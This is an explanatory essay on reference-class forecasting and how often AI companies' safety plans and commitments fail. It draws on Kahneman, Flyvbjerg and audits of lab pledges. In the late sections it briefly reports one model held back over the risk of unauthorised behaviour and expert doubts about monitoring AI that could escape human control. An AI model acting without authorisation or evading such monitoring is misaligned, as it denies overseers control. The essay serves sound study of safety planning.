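# Outside-View Pessimism About One's Own AI Safety Plan

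## What it means to doubt one's own plan from the outside

Several companies and research groups have set out safety plans, which are strategies for avoiding a catastrophe while building advanced artificial intelligence or holding off from building it. Outside-view pessimism about a safety plan is the expectation, based on the failure of most similar plans, that it will fail, however good it looks to the people who drew it up. The idea comes from the psychology of forecasting. It is usually illustrated with a story about a school textbook, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman often told as an example of his own poor judgment.

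### The textbook team

In 1976 Kahneman was working on a curriculum to teach judgment and decision making in Israeli high schools. He had assembled a team of experienced teachers, a few of his psychology students, and Seymour Fox, dean of the Hebrew University's School of Education and an expert on curriculum development. After about a year of meeting every Friday afternoon, they had written a detailed outline and a couple of chapters and taught a few trial lessons. Kahneman recalls in *Beware the 'inside view'* that he then asked everyone to write down, before any discussion, how long the team would need to hand a finished draft to the Ministry of Education. The answers centred on two years and ranged from one and a half to two and a half.

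Kahneman next asked Fox how much longer other teams that had developed a curriculum from scratch had needed, counting from the stage this team had reached. Fox knew several such teams in detail. He said about 40 percent of them had never finished. He could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. When asked how Kahneman's team compared with those teams in skill and resources, he rated it slightly below average.

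Fox had known all this when he wrote down his own estimate of about two years. A listener at a master class suggested that he had been tactful. Kahneman (2007), in *A Short Course in Thinking About Thinking*, disagreed and said that Fox had never connected what he knew about other teams with his forecast for this one. Nobody on the team wanted to give six or seven more years to a project with those odds. They debated for a few minutes and then carried on as before. The book took another eight years. By then Kahneman had left the country and the Ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and nobody ever used the book.

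The story is weak evidence. Fox was working from memory, and Kahneman admitted to the class that after so many tellings he could not be sure whether he remembered the event or the story. He also attributes the accuracy of Fox's forecast to luck and does not count it in favour of the method, which has to be judged by proper studies. The story is useful because it compares two ways of forecasting that were both available to the same man.

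The team's slips of paper recorded an *inside view*, a forecast made from the details of the plan. The members extrapolated from how many chapters they meant to write and how long two of them had taken. Kahneman thinks that the early chapters were easier than the rest and that the team was most committed when it wrote them. Nobody foresaw the divorces, illnesses and problems with officials that delayed the work. Each such mishap is too improbable to plan for, but at least one is likely to happen. If twenty independent mishaps each have a 5 percent chance of happening, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent.

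When pressed, Fox gave an *outside view*, a forecast based on how similar cases turned out. The other curriculum teams were his *reference class*, the set of past cases that a forecaster groups with the present one. His 40 percent was a *base rate*, the share of that class with a given outcome. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Kahneman and Dan Lovallo write that decision makers tend to treat their problem as unique and ignore such statistics about past cases.

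People also use the two terms for other contrasts. *Inside vs. outside view*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists two: reasoning alone versus taking account of what other reasoners think, and a first-person versus a third-person perspective. Only the forecasting sense matters to the argument about plans. In that sense, a lab that defers to every expert in the field is still taking an inside view if the experts are all looking at the details of the plan.

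A little notation helps here. A *conditional probability* is the probability of one thing given that another is true:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

The probability of A given B is the share of cases where B holds in which A holds too. Fox gave no total, but if he had ten teams in mind, four gave up and six finished, all after seven to ten years. The probability that a team in this class finishes is then 6/10. The probability that a team takes at least seven years, given that it finishes, is 6/6. The probability that a team finishes within two and a half years, as every member of Kahneman's team expected to do, is 0/10. Ten cases cannot prove that finishing that quickly is impossible, but they give good reason not to count on it.

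Conditioning on more information changes the estimate. In Kahneman's example, the best guess at the height of a woman known only to live in New York City is the average for women there. Learning that her son is the starting centre of his school basketball team raises that guess. Similarly, Fox's "below average" should have pushed the team's chance of finishing a little under 60 percent, though exactly how far is unclear. *kahnemans planning anecdote*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces a passage from the 1993 paper in which Kahneman and Lovallo report the 40 percent failure rate and soon afterwards speak of "an even chance of failure". They may have been adjusting for the team's rank, or just rounding.

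### What a lab's plan contains, and three ways for it to fail

The large AI companies have similar safety plans. *All the labs AI safety plans* (2025), a summary from the website AISafety.info, compares the 2025 frameworks published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Each company commits to testing its models during development for dangerous capabilities, especially in biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research itself. If a model reaches a set threshold, the company must reduce the risk to a level it calls acceptable before proceeding, for instance by monitoring for misuse and protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) from theft. The plans also include alignment research, which aims to make a system's goals and behaviour the ones its developers intend, and a view on when to slow down, which the companies have been revising.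 In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic commits to delaying a highly capable model when it has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot yet argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. A month later, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward.

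A plan like this can fail because the group abandons it, carries it out badly, or carries it out as written and finds that it does not work. The differences matter because the remedies have little in common.

Fox was counting abandonment, which can be partial. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic used to commit itself to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place in time, and that it dropped this commitment in its February 2026 rewrite. Anthropic lowered none of its existing protections and keeps the option of pausing. Its stated reason is that if one careful developer stops while others go on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. Readers who accept this reason will see the change as a repair to the plan, while those who thought the pause was the part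 that mattered will see it as abandoning the plan's core. Anyone compiling a failure rate has to decide whether to count such a change as abandonment.

Bad execution is easier to recognise. On its page of updates to the policy, Anthropic (2026) lists lapses from the first year. The company finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests left out basic elicitation techniques, which are methods for drawing out everything a model can do. Anthropic judged the danger from these lapses minimal, and nothing on the list suggests otherwise. But weak elicitation could matter later, because if a test fails to draw out a dangerous ability, the model will pass when it should have triggered safeguards.

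If a plan is mistaken, following it carefully will not correct the mistake. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes this charge against Anthropic, whose best practice he calls "woefully inadequate". He is responding to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), says that developers can make the risks very small with the right choices. Both claims are predictions. No lab has yet followed a plan through to the advanced AI it was written for, so there is no direct evidence about this kind of failure.

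These possibilities combine by multiplication:

P(success) = P(kept) × P(done well | kept) × P(works | kept and done well)

With invented figures of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5, the product is 0.21, so the plan succeeds about one time in five even though none of the three numbers looks hopeless. The formula leaves out the chance that a group botches or drops its plan and still comes through unharmed. A failure rate can also conceal projects that finish without achieving their purpose. Fox's figure concerned only whether teams finished, and by that measure Kahneman's team, which produced a book, belongs with the 60 percent that succeeded. But Kahneman had wanted teenagers to learn to reason about uncertainty, and he called the result "completely worthless".

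### The argument in steps

A pessimist about her own safety plan can now put her case in a few lines.

1. Most plans in the reference class failed.
2. My plan belongs to that class.
3. Nothing I know sets my plan apart from the plans that failed.
4. So my plan will probably fail.

She may then go further:

5. My having chosen this plan is itself more bad news about it.

Whether most of the plans failed is a factual question. A researcher can answer it by counting, after deciding what qualifies as a plan and which of the three kinds of failure to include.

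Whether her plan belongs with them depends on how she classifies it, and no classification is given in advance. Kahneman thought the choice was straightforward for the textbook project, since the obvious comparison was with other people developing curricula, but he warned that it is often difficult. A lab's safety plan is a voluntary pledge in a competitive industry, a research programme, and an attempt at something nobody has done. There is no reason to expect those classes to have the same failure rate.

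The claim that nothing sets the plan apart is about the planner's evidence, so it can be true of a plan that will succeed if she has no way of telling that it will. Fox could name no relevant factor that distinguished the textbook team favourably. Amodei thinks he can name one for Anthropic. He writes that its track record validates its strategy, since the company has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't. Even if Amodei is right about the track record, such sacrifices distinguish a plan from others in its class only if the groups that failed did not make them too.

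The pessimist infers from how often similar projects fail that the plan will probably fail too. This doesn't prove that it will, because all three premises can be true of a plan that succeeds. Amodei objects to treating AI development as a roll of dice with some fixed chance of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on what developers do. That seems right, but a pessimist can agree with it. The curriculum teams' choices also affected whether they finished, and 40 percent of the teams still gave up. A base rate already reflects the choices people made. To expect a better result, a lab needs some reason to think it will choose differently from its predecessors, so the dispute returns to what sets its plan apart.

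A planner's choice of a plan can itself be evidence against the plan's success. Suppose 20 of 100 plans succeed, and groups with her tastes and blind spots picked 40 of the 100, of which only 4 succeeded. A plan drawn at random has a 20 percent chance of success, but one picked by a planner of her type has a 10 percent chance. Her choice indicates which sort of plan it is likely to be, without making the plan any worse. Decision theorists disagree about whether she should let this evidence affect what she chooses. Under causal decision theory she weighs only what her choice would cause, while under evidential decision theory she also weighs what it would indicate.

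None of the five steps considers an alternative, so a low chance of success does not by itself make a plan the wrong choice. Kahneman believes his team should have quit, but the 40 percent chance of failure was only part of the reason. A 60 percent chance of a finished textbook might have justified two more years of Friday afternoons, but not seven, and the members would have lost little by stopping beyond the work already done. A lab that gives up its safety plan may be in a different position, because its competitors go on building. If a plan has a 10 percent chance of averting a catastrophe and every alternative, including doing nothing, has a 5 percent chance, the plan will probably fail but is still the best available on that measure.

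The comparison also depends on whether the group will stick to the plan it picks. Suppose a rival plan would succeed 30 percent of the time if completed. If the group has only a one in five chance of completing it, and a plan dropped halfway achieves nothing, the rival has a 6 percent chance of succeeding in that group's hands. The group does better with the plan that has a 10 percent chance.

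## How reference-class forecasting works and how well it predicts

A year after the textbook team's meeting, Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky wrote *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), which describes a procedure for experts to use the outside view when estimating uncertain quantities. In one example, a publisher estimates how many copies a new novel will sell. The publisher knows the author and the plot, and also roughly how novels sell in general. Reference-class forecasting, which grew out of their proposal, starts from how such books usually sell and then adjusts for what the publisher knows about this one.

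### From a class of cases to a forecast

Kahneman and Tversky's version has five steps.

1. Choose a reference class. For the novel, this could be the same author's books, books on the same topic, or all hardcover novels. A broad class supplies more data but mixes in books that have little in common with this one. A narrow class compares like with like, but the new book may fall outside anything in it.
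2. Find the distribution of outcomes in the class, meaning the average and the spread around it.
3. Make an intuitive estimate from what is particular to this case.
4. Work out how well such estimates have predicted outcomes before. The measure is a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if the estimates are unrelated to the outcomes and 1 if they predict them perfectly.
5. Move the intuitive estimate towards the class average to the extent that ρ falls short of 1.

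The last step amounts to a formula:

forecast = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Suppose books of this type sell 4,000 copies on average and the publisher expects this one to sell 12,000. He also thinks he could pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80 percent of the time. Guessing would get 50 percent, so Kahneman and Tversky rescale the figure to 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 and use that as a rough value for ρ. The forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000, or 8,800 copies. If the publisher's impressions were unrelated to sales, ρ would be 0 and the forecast would be 4,000 for every manuscript, however brilliant it seemed. Likewise, a planner's favorable impression of her own plan should count only as far as impressions like hers have predicted success in the past.

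One reason to look up the reference class before judging the case is to avoid anchoring on the plan. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* attributes over-optimistic forecasts to the inside view, which anchors predictions on plans and scenarios. According to Kahneman and Tversky, planners who start from their plan and add a safety margin rarely add enough, because their adjusted estimate stays too close to the original.

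This procedure will almost never predict a best-seller, and an expert might object to it for that reason. Kahneman and Tversky concede the point but answer that a fallible judge can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly calling many others exceptional, which they say usually does more harm than good.

They treat the range around a forecast in the same way. Under standard statistical assumptions, the range for one case is √(1 − ρ²) times as wide as the range for the whole class. With ρ at 0.4, this factor is 0.92, so a judge with some real skill is justified in narrowing the range by only 8 percent. Most people narrow it far more. When they give a range they are 98 percent sure contains the answer, the answer typically lies outside it more than a quarter of the time.

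Some forecasters would leave out the adjustment. In *Planning Fallacy*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky advises asking how long similar projects took and ignoring whatever is special about this one. He writes that the answer will sound "hideously long" and will be true. He limits the advice to projects broadly similar to earlier ones. Kahneman and Tversky would leave out the adjustment only when ρ is zero.

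### A tram line in Edinburgh

Governments have applied the method to construction costs. In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, Flyvbjerg (2006) describes how he and the consultancy Cowi prepared cost corrections for the UK Department for Transport. From 2004, the department required local authorities to use these corrections when applying for transport funding. His procedure has three steps: choosing a class of past projects, establishing the distribution of their cost overruns, and placing the new project in that distribution. An overrun is the percentage by which the final cost exceeded the estimate. From the distribution he derives an *uplift*, a percentage that planners must add to their budget.

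The uplift depends on how much risk the funder will accept. Let F(x) be the share of past projects that overran by x percent or less. If the funder accepts a probability r of going over budget, the uplift u is the number for which

F(u) = 1 − r

Flyvbjerg's reference class for roads had 172 completed projects, and 80 percent of them overran their budgets by 32 percent or less. A funder who accepts a 20 percent risk of going over budget adds 32 percent to the estimate, so a £100 million road gets a budget of £132 million. A funder who accepts a 50 percent risk adds 15 percent. Railways need a larger increase than roads at every level of risk.

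| Accepted risk of overrun | Uplift for roads | Uplift for rail |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% | 40% |
| 20% | 32% | 57% |
| 10% | 45% | 68% |

The first recorded use of reference-class forecasting was in October 2004, when the engineering firm Ove Arup reviewed the case for Edinburgh's Tram Line 2 for a committee of the Scottish Parliament. The promoter had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added £64 million, or 25 percent, for contingencies and optimism, making about £320 million. Arup treated the line as a rail project and calculated that the budget needed to be £400 million, 57 percent above the base cost, for an 80 percent chance of being enough. For a 50 percent chance, it needed to be £357 million, 40 percent above the base cost. If the tram was a typical rail project, the promoter's budget was therefore more likely than not to be too small.

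Arup suspected that even £400 million was low, because the uplifts apply to estimates made when a funder decides whether to build, and Line 2 was at an earlier stage. The department's guidance allowed a smaller uplift if planners had strong evidence that they controlled risk better than their predecessors, but Arup found the case for a smaller uplift weak. When Flyvbjerg published the example, there was no final cost to compare with either figure, so it illustrates the method but is not evidence of its accuracy.

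His data on ordinary forecasts are much stronger. Costs exceeded estimates by an average of 44.7 percent for rail, 33.8 percent for bridges and tunnels, and 20.4 percent for roads. Rail lines carried on average 51.4 percent fewer passengers than forecast. Flyvbjerg reasons that poor data and crude models are not to blame, because the errors did not scatter around zero and the cost errors had not shrunk in 70 years, even as the tools improved. He blames optimism and *strategic misrepresentation*, in which promoters knowingly understate costs to win funding. Reference classes can correct for either, but a promoter who wants a misleading number has no reason to use them. Flyvbjerg therefore wants independent reviewers and penalties for forecasters who keep misleading people. A company publishing a safety plan also has regulators and investors to reassure, so an outsider should allow for both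 optimism and misrepresentation in the plan.

These figures establish that planners err in a predictable direction. They leave open how much better a planner does by consulting a reference class.

### Tests of the method

In 1977 Kahneman and Tversky described their procedures as suggestions that nobody had systematically evaluated. The best-known experiments since then concern the *planning fallacy*, the tendency to expect one's own project to go as planned while knowing that most similar ones ran late. In *Exploring the “Planning Fallacy”*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) studied it in university students, who had no funding to gain from optimism.

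Buehler and colleagues began with 37 students who were close to finishing an honours thesis. The 33 who submitted during the study had predicted that they would need 34 days on average, but they took 56. Fewer than a third of the full sample finished by their own best estimate. The students had also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as possible, and fewer than half met that date. Still, students who predicted later dates tended to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77 between prediction and outcome. This supports correcting such estimates rather than ignoring them.

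To see where the optimism came from, Buehler and colleagues had another group think aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. About 71 percent of the group's recorded thoughts were plans for doing the work. Only 7 percent were about past experience, and 3 percent were about things that might go wrong.

In the experiment that comes closest to testing an outside view, 123 students had a computer assignment that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks. Some students just predicted when they would finish. Others first recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments. The rest also recalled this, then worked out the date their usual habit implied and described how they might come to finish on that date.

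Recalling the past did little by itself. Students who only predicted gave dates that were 1.3 days too early on average, and those who also recalled gave dates that were 1.0 day too early. Among those who had to connect the past with the present task, the average bias almost vanished, and 60 percent finished by their predicted date, against 29 percent of those who only predicted. But the typical size of the error stayed about the same, at 1.9 days compared with 1.8, because enough students had become too pessimistic to balance those who were still too optimistic. This helps someone budgeting many projects at once, because the errors cancel out, but it doesn't help much with a single project.

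The students' memories would also have misled them if they had followed Yudkowsky's advice. They remembered usually finishing about a day before a deadline, but on this assignment, those with two weeks finished after 9.1 days on average, almost five days early. Outsiders did no better when Buehler and colleagues asked them to predict when the students who had received no special instructions would finish. These outsiders, who were also students, guessed 8.5 days on average, while the actual average was 6.8.

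Friesdorf (2020), in *Using Our Past to Predict Our Future*, tested the full method on personal projects by asking people to list similar past projects and how much earlier or later than expected they had finished each one. She found that the method reduced optimistic bias in three of four studies, which had 1,425 participants in total. The shifts were modest: in a study of 484 American adults, those who used the method predicted they would finish 0.6 days before their deadline, compared with 1.8 days for those who predicted without it.

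Her weakest study, with students, helps explain why the gains are small. A software error lost the predictions of two groups, and the other groups showed little sign of an effect. Students who simply predicted twice moved their answers 0.3 days later. Those who went through past projects between the two predictions moved theirs 0.6 days later, but the difference between the two shifts was too small to distinguish from chance. The method also didn't make students better at telling which projects would run late, and Friesdorf suspects that they were making crude corrections. They may also have been working from bad data, since they recalled finishing past projects slightly earlier than predicted but finished the current one almost half a day later than predicted.

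Comparisons that use records of real projects favour the method more clearly. *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) compared it with project managers' usual techniques. These include Monte Carlo simulation, which simulates a project many times with randomly varied inputs, and earned value management, which extrapolates from the work done and money spent so far. Reference-class forecasting performed best for both cost and time. The less clear results of the student experiments make sense if the method's accuracy depends on the quality of the records it uses.

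### First plans in a puzzle game

Unlike road builders, who can learn from their mistakes on the next road, people planning for advanced AI may not always get a second attempt. *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and “Cope”*, a LessWrong post, describes an exercise meant to resemble this situation. A workshop organiser gave participants levels of the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, which players normally solve by trial and error. The participants had to write out a complete solution before making a move and say how likely each step was to work.

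Three young alignment researchers took part separately. Each decided that the puzzle level looked impossible unless some doubtful assumption was true, and gave that assumption a probability of about 70 percent. When it proved false and the plan failed, each picked a second assumption and later a third, still at around 70 percent, though one researcher once went down to 60. All nine predictions were wrong. Nine independent predictions, each with a 70 percent chance of being right, would all fail about once in 50,000 times. These were not independent, since each researcher was stuck on one puzzle, but the researchers should have become less confident as the failures mounted. The organiser thinks they believed the assumptions because their plans needed them to be true.

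A later group, with more experienced and more pessimistic people, did better. One member solved the level on the first attempt, and another failed but had given a suitably low estimate of success. Someone else gave about even odds on each of three attempts and was shaken by how unexpected the mistakes were.

A commenter on the post objected that failing at a puzzle designed to mislead is weak evidence about ordinary projects, and expected first plans to succeed far more often in a game about building bridges. The organiser acknowledged that puzzles are more counterintuitive than most of reality, but noted that they are also clearer than research problems and are sure to have a solution. The same commenter thought a misleading puzzle does resemble a security problem, where an opponent is looking for the flaw, so the exercise's relevance to AI depends partly on whether AI systems will work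 against their safeguards. Another commenter argued that if reasoning about unfamiliar things is so hard, people should distrust predictions of doom as much as plans for avoiding it. That is a fair point about general uncertainty, but the researchers' errors all favoured the plan they were about to try, which is a specific reason to doubt planners' confidence, even though a few sessions with a game are too little evidence to estimate how often safety plans fail.

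### What people now call an outside view

*Taboo “Outside View”* (Kokotajlo, 2021) argues against using the phrase “outside view” loosely. Citing the puzzle results as “the outside view” on AI safety would be an example. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, had heard people use the phrase for extending a trend, averaging the results of several methods, deferring to experts or markets, and distrusting whatever sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about 20 percent of uses had anything to do with reference classes. One model of when transformative AI would arrive appears on both his list of outside views and his list of inside views.

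Kokotajlo's main complaint is that these other methods get credibility from research that did not test them. For example, someone might notice that people in her circle are inclined to expect AI soon, and so push her own forecast back a few years. She is correcting for a bias, but she chose the size of the correction by intuition and ignored any biases in the other direction. Analogies get credibility from the same research. Kokotajlo describes an analogy as a reference class held to lower standards, with fewer cases and weaker similarities. He doesn't object to using analogies or any of the other methods, but he wants people to name the method they are using instead of calling it an "outside view".

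Several readers defended the wider sense of "outside view". One found the inside/outside distinction useful in everyday thinking and argued that misuse is no reason to drop the terms, since people also misuse "truth" and "capitalism". This reader wanted speakers to say what they mean when it matters. Another uses "outside" for reasoning from patterns and "inside" for reasoning from mechanisms, without implying that reasoning from patterns is better or has scientific support.

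The wider sense can be a handy label, but construction data and project records support only the narrow one. A pessimist who recalls three ambitious safety plans that came to nothing is drawing an analogy. The analogy may be good, but Flyvbjerg's data on 172 roads don't strengthen it.

### When the method can be trusted

The roads made a good reference class partly because there were so many of them. If 20 percent of 172 independent projects exceed some overrun, the standard error of that share is about 3 percentage points. With ten projects it is about 13 points, and the forecaster can hardly tell a moderate risk from a large one. Reference classes can be far larger where data on firms are plentiful. *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (2024) compares 43 analysts' forecasts of Amazon's sales growth with the growth of 1,073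 comparable firms.

The forecaster also has to know how the cases turned out and measure them on a comparable scale. Friesdorf's students show how unreliable memory can be. *Emerge of scaling in project schedules* (2023) argues that even good records can mislead when they are pooled on the wrong scale. Suppose two projects each finished six months late, but one was planned to take a year and the other ten years. As shares of the planned time, their delays are 50 percent and 5 percent. Forecasters have usually divided by the planned time, but if delays don't grow in proportion to it, the pooled figures will give wrong estimates for new projects. A better scale can also make different projects comparable. Kahneman and Tversky point out that the costs of developing two very different products may be unrelated, while their percentage overruns both reflect how realistic the planners were.

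Finally, whatever produced the past outcomes must still be operating. Kahneman and Tversky described weather forecasters as an exception to overconfidence because their stated ranges for the next day's temperature were about as reliable as they claimed. Forecasters see the same signs repeatedly and learn the next day whether they were right. Road builders, by contrast, have not improved in 70 years, which is why their old overruns are a guide to new ones. Using the method can also change the process. Flyvbjerg warns that contractors may spend a larger budget because it is there, in which case the uplift raises the costs it was meant to predict.

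New technology makes all of these conditions harder to meet. In 1977, Kahneman and Tversky thought that some questions had almost no relevant record, such as the demand for nuclear energy in 2000 and the date of a cure for leukaemia. Flyvbjerg is more hopeful about applying the method to novel projects, and planners do tend to overestimate how unusual their projects are. But the projects he expects to benefit most are new to the people running them and use technology that others know well, such as a city's first metro. A safety plan for advanced AI is new to its planners and concerns systems that nobody has yet built, so the pessimist has to find out how much of a record there is before she can take a failure rate from it.

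## What has happened to AI safety plans so far

Nobody keeps a register of AI safety plans comparable to the 172 finished roads Flyvbjerg could look up. A pessimist has to piece one together from other records: promises companies made, grades experts gave them, the histories of labs whose founders meant to be careful, and the early years of other dangerous technologies. These records cover different things, and the failure rates range from near zero to near 100%.

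### Promises to governments

The largest count covers the voluntary commitments that the White House secured from 16 AI companies. Seven signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. Their promises included testing their models for dangers, protecting model weights from theft and reporting publicly on safety. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They gave a company a point for each indicator that its own documents, published by the end of 2024, showed it had met.

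On average, the companies earned 54 percent of the points. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent and Apple lowest with 13 percent. If each missing point counts as a failure, this class has a failure rate of 46 percent. The scores measure whether companies keep their promises, not whether the promised measures work, so a company could score 100 percent even if its tests missed every danger.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, which had three indicators. Eleven companies met none of them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft met two each, and the other two companies met one each, for a total of 8 points out of 48, or 17 percent. However, some of the signatories hardly develop models of their own, so they had little to protect.

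These scores could be too low or too high. A zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish proof, and describing their security in detail may weaken it. But the scoring was also generous. Companies got credit for a constructive step even if they did other things that undermined it, and those that make no audio or images got full marks for watermarking them. Two members of the team scored everything separately and agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores before discussing the rest. They attributed much of the disagreement to the commitments' vague wording.

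A planner at a leading lab should also hesitate to use the overall average. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that includes the largest developers, averaged 74 percent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 percent. The six are a better match for her lab, but they are a small sample.

AI companies made a second set of promises at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Sixteen companies signed at the summit, four joined later, and twelve of the twenty have published a policy, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* counts the remaining eight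 as having broken their promise as of late 2025.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories with no framework, among them Mistral and Zhipu. Whether IBM and Samsung also failed is a matter of judgment. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Counting both as failures raises the failure rate from 30 to 40 percent. The signatories also promised to stop work on a model that is too dangerous, which is harder than publishing a framework, and a count of published frameworks cannot show which companies would do it.

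### Promises the labs made on their own

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. It promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years. Less than a year later it dissolved the team. About six anonymous people familiar with the team told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team never received anything close to 20 percent and that the company's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for more. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

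One of these people said that nobody had ever defined how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 5 percent a year for four years, or very little until the final year. Such a vague promise is hard to call broken at any given moment, but OpenAI dissolved the team with more than three of the four years left, so this is a fairly clear case of abandonment. The team, which had about 25 members at the end, published experiments on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but it did not last long enough for anyone to learn whether its larger research programme would have succeeded.

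Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to withdraw its promise to pause is harder to classify. Anthropic cites both competitive pressure and the difficulty of measuring risk. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that they are safe in this area. But passing these tests does not prove that a model is dangerous, and by the time a slower laboratory trial is finished, more powerful models are available. Anthropic had hoped that governments and other companies would be persuaded to act when a model crossed a threshold, but the evidence was too ambiguous for it to make a strong case to them.

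Anthropic also concluded that it could not meet some of the later requirements alone. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that protecting model weights against the most capable state hackers is not currently possible. Anthropic could have formally kept the promise by defining the later safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

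GovAI points out that the promise was weaker than it looked from the start. A footnote in the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless competitor heading for imminent catastrophe. The second version widened this exception to cover any competitor about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The GovAI researchers had thought it unlikely that Anthropic would actually pause. They worry that without the promise Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. But on balance they prefer an honest statement of what the company will do to a promise it would not keep.

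This promise was never tested, because Anthropic withdrew it before reaching a point where it would have had to stop. Whether to count the withdrawal as a failure depends partly on how much the exception had already weakened the promise. It is also unclear how many plans to count. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, which could be one plan that Anthropic kept improving or several that it gave up.

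### Restraint that a count of promises misses

Companies have kept some important commitments too. Anthropic's policy required stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, for models that might help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic activated them in May 2025 and reports that they were feasible at a reasonable cost. In autumn 2026 the company promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Amodei writes that such evaluators have since begun work.

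In September 2026 OpenAI held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after checking it against a safety standard. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. NPR calls the decision a delay, but Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed it would not release the model.

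Anthropic's delay of its next training run, announced on 30 November, goes further because it affects a model that does not exist yet. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. He called a six-week delay substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to projects such as alignment.

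InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a Chinese report on the same announcement, says that Anthropic also postponed the release of some models until it had better filters against misuse, and restricted the use of another inside the company. It adds that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. That is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require.

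Outsiders can't easily tell how much the training delay sets Anthropic back. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader wondered whether the company had just finished a round of initial training and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another thought an employee would expose the delay if it were a pretence. A third pointed to the transfer of staff as a sign that the change is real. The transfer seems to be the better evidence, since it would be a large sacrifice to make just for appearances. If Anthropic extends the delay in January because its safety work has fallen short, that will be stronger evidence still.

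The delay also shows a problem with counting promises. Nine months after Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, it chose to postpone a training run. Someone counting promises would record the withdrawal as a failure but leave out the postponement.

### Expert grades

The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, is the broadest assessment of the plans themselves. For the July edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. One area, existential safety, covers how well a company is prepared for AI that could escape human control.

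| Company | Overall, July 2026 | Overall, winter 2025 | Existential safety, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D | F |
| Mistral | F | not graded | F |

The institute's written summary gives C- as the highest grade for existential safety, but no company in its table gets more than a D+. The reviewers gave the companies some credit for their attempts but called the attempts "entirely inadequate". They doubted the approaches the labs rely on most, interpretability (studying what happens inside a model) and monitoring a model's written reasoning, objecting that detecting a problem does not prevent it. They also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or cancelling pledges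 to pause on their own if they came close to certain danger thresholds.

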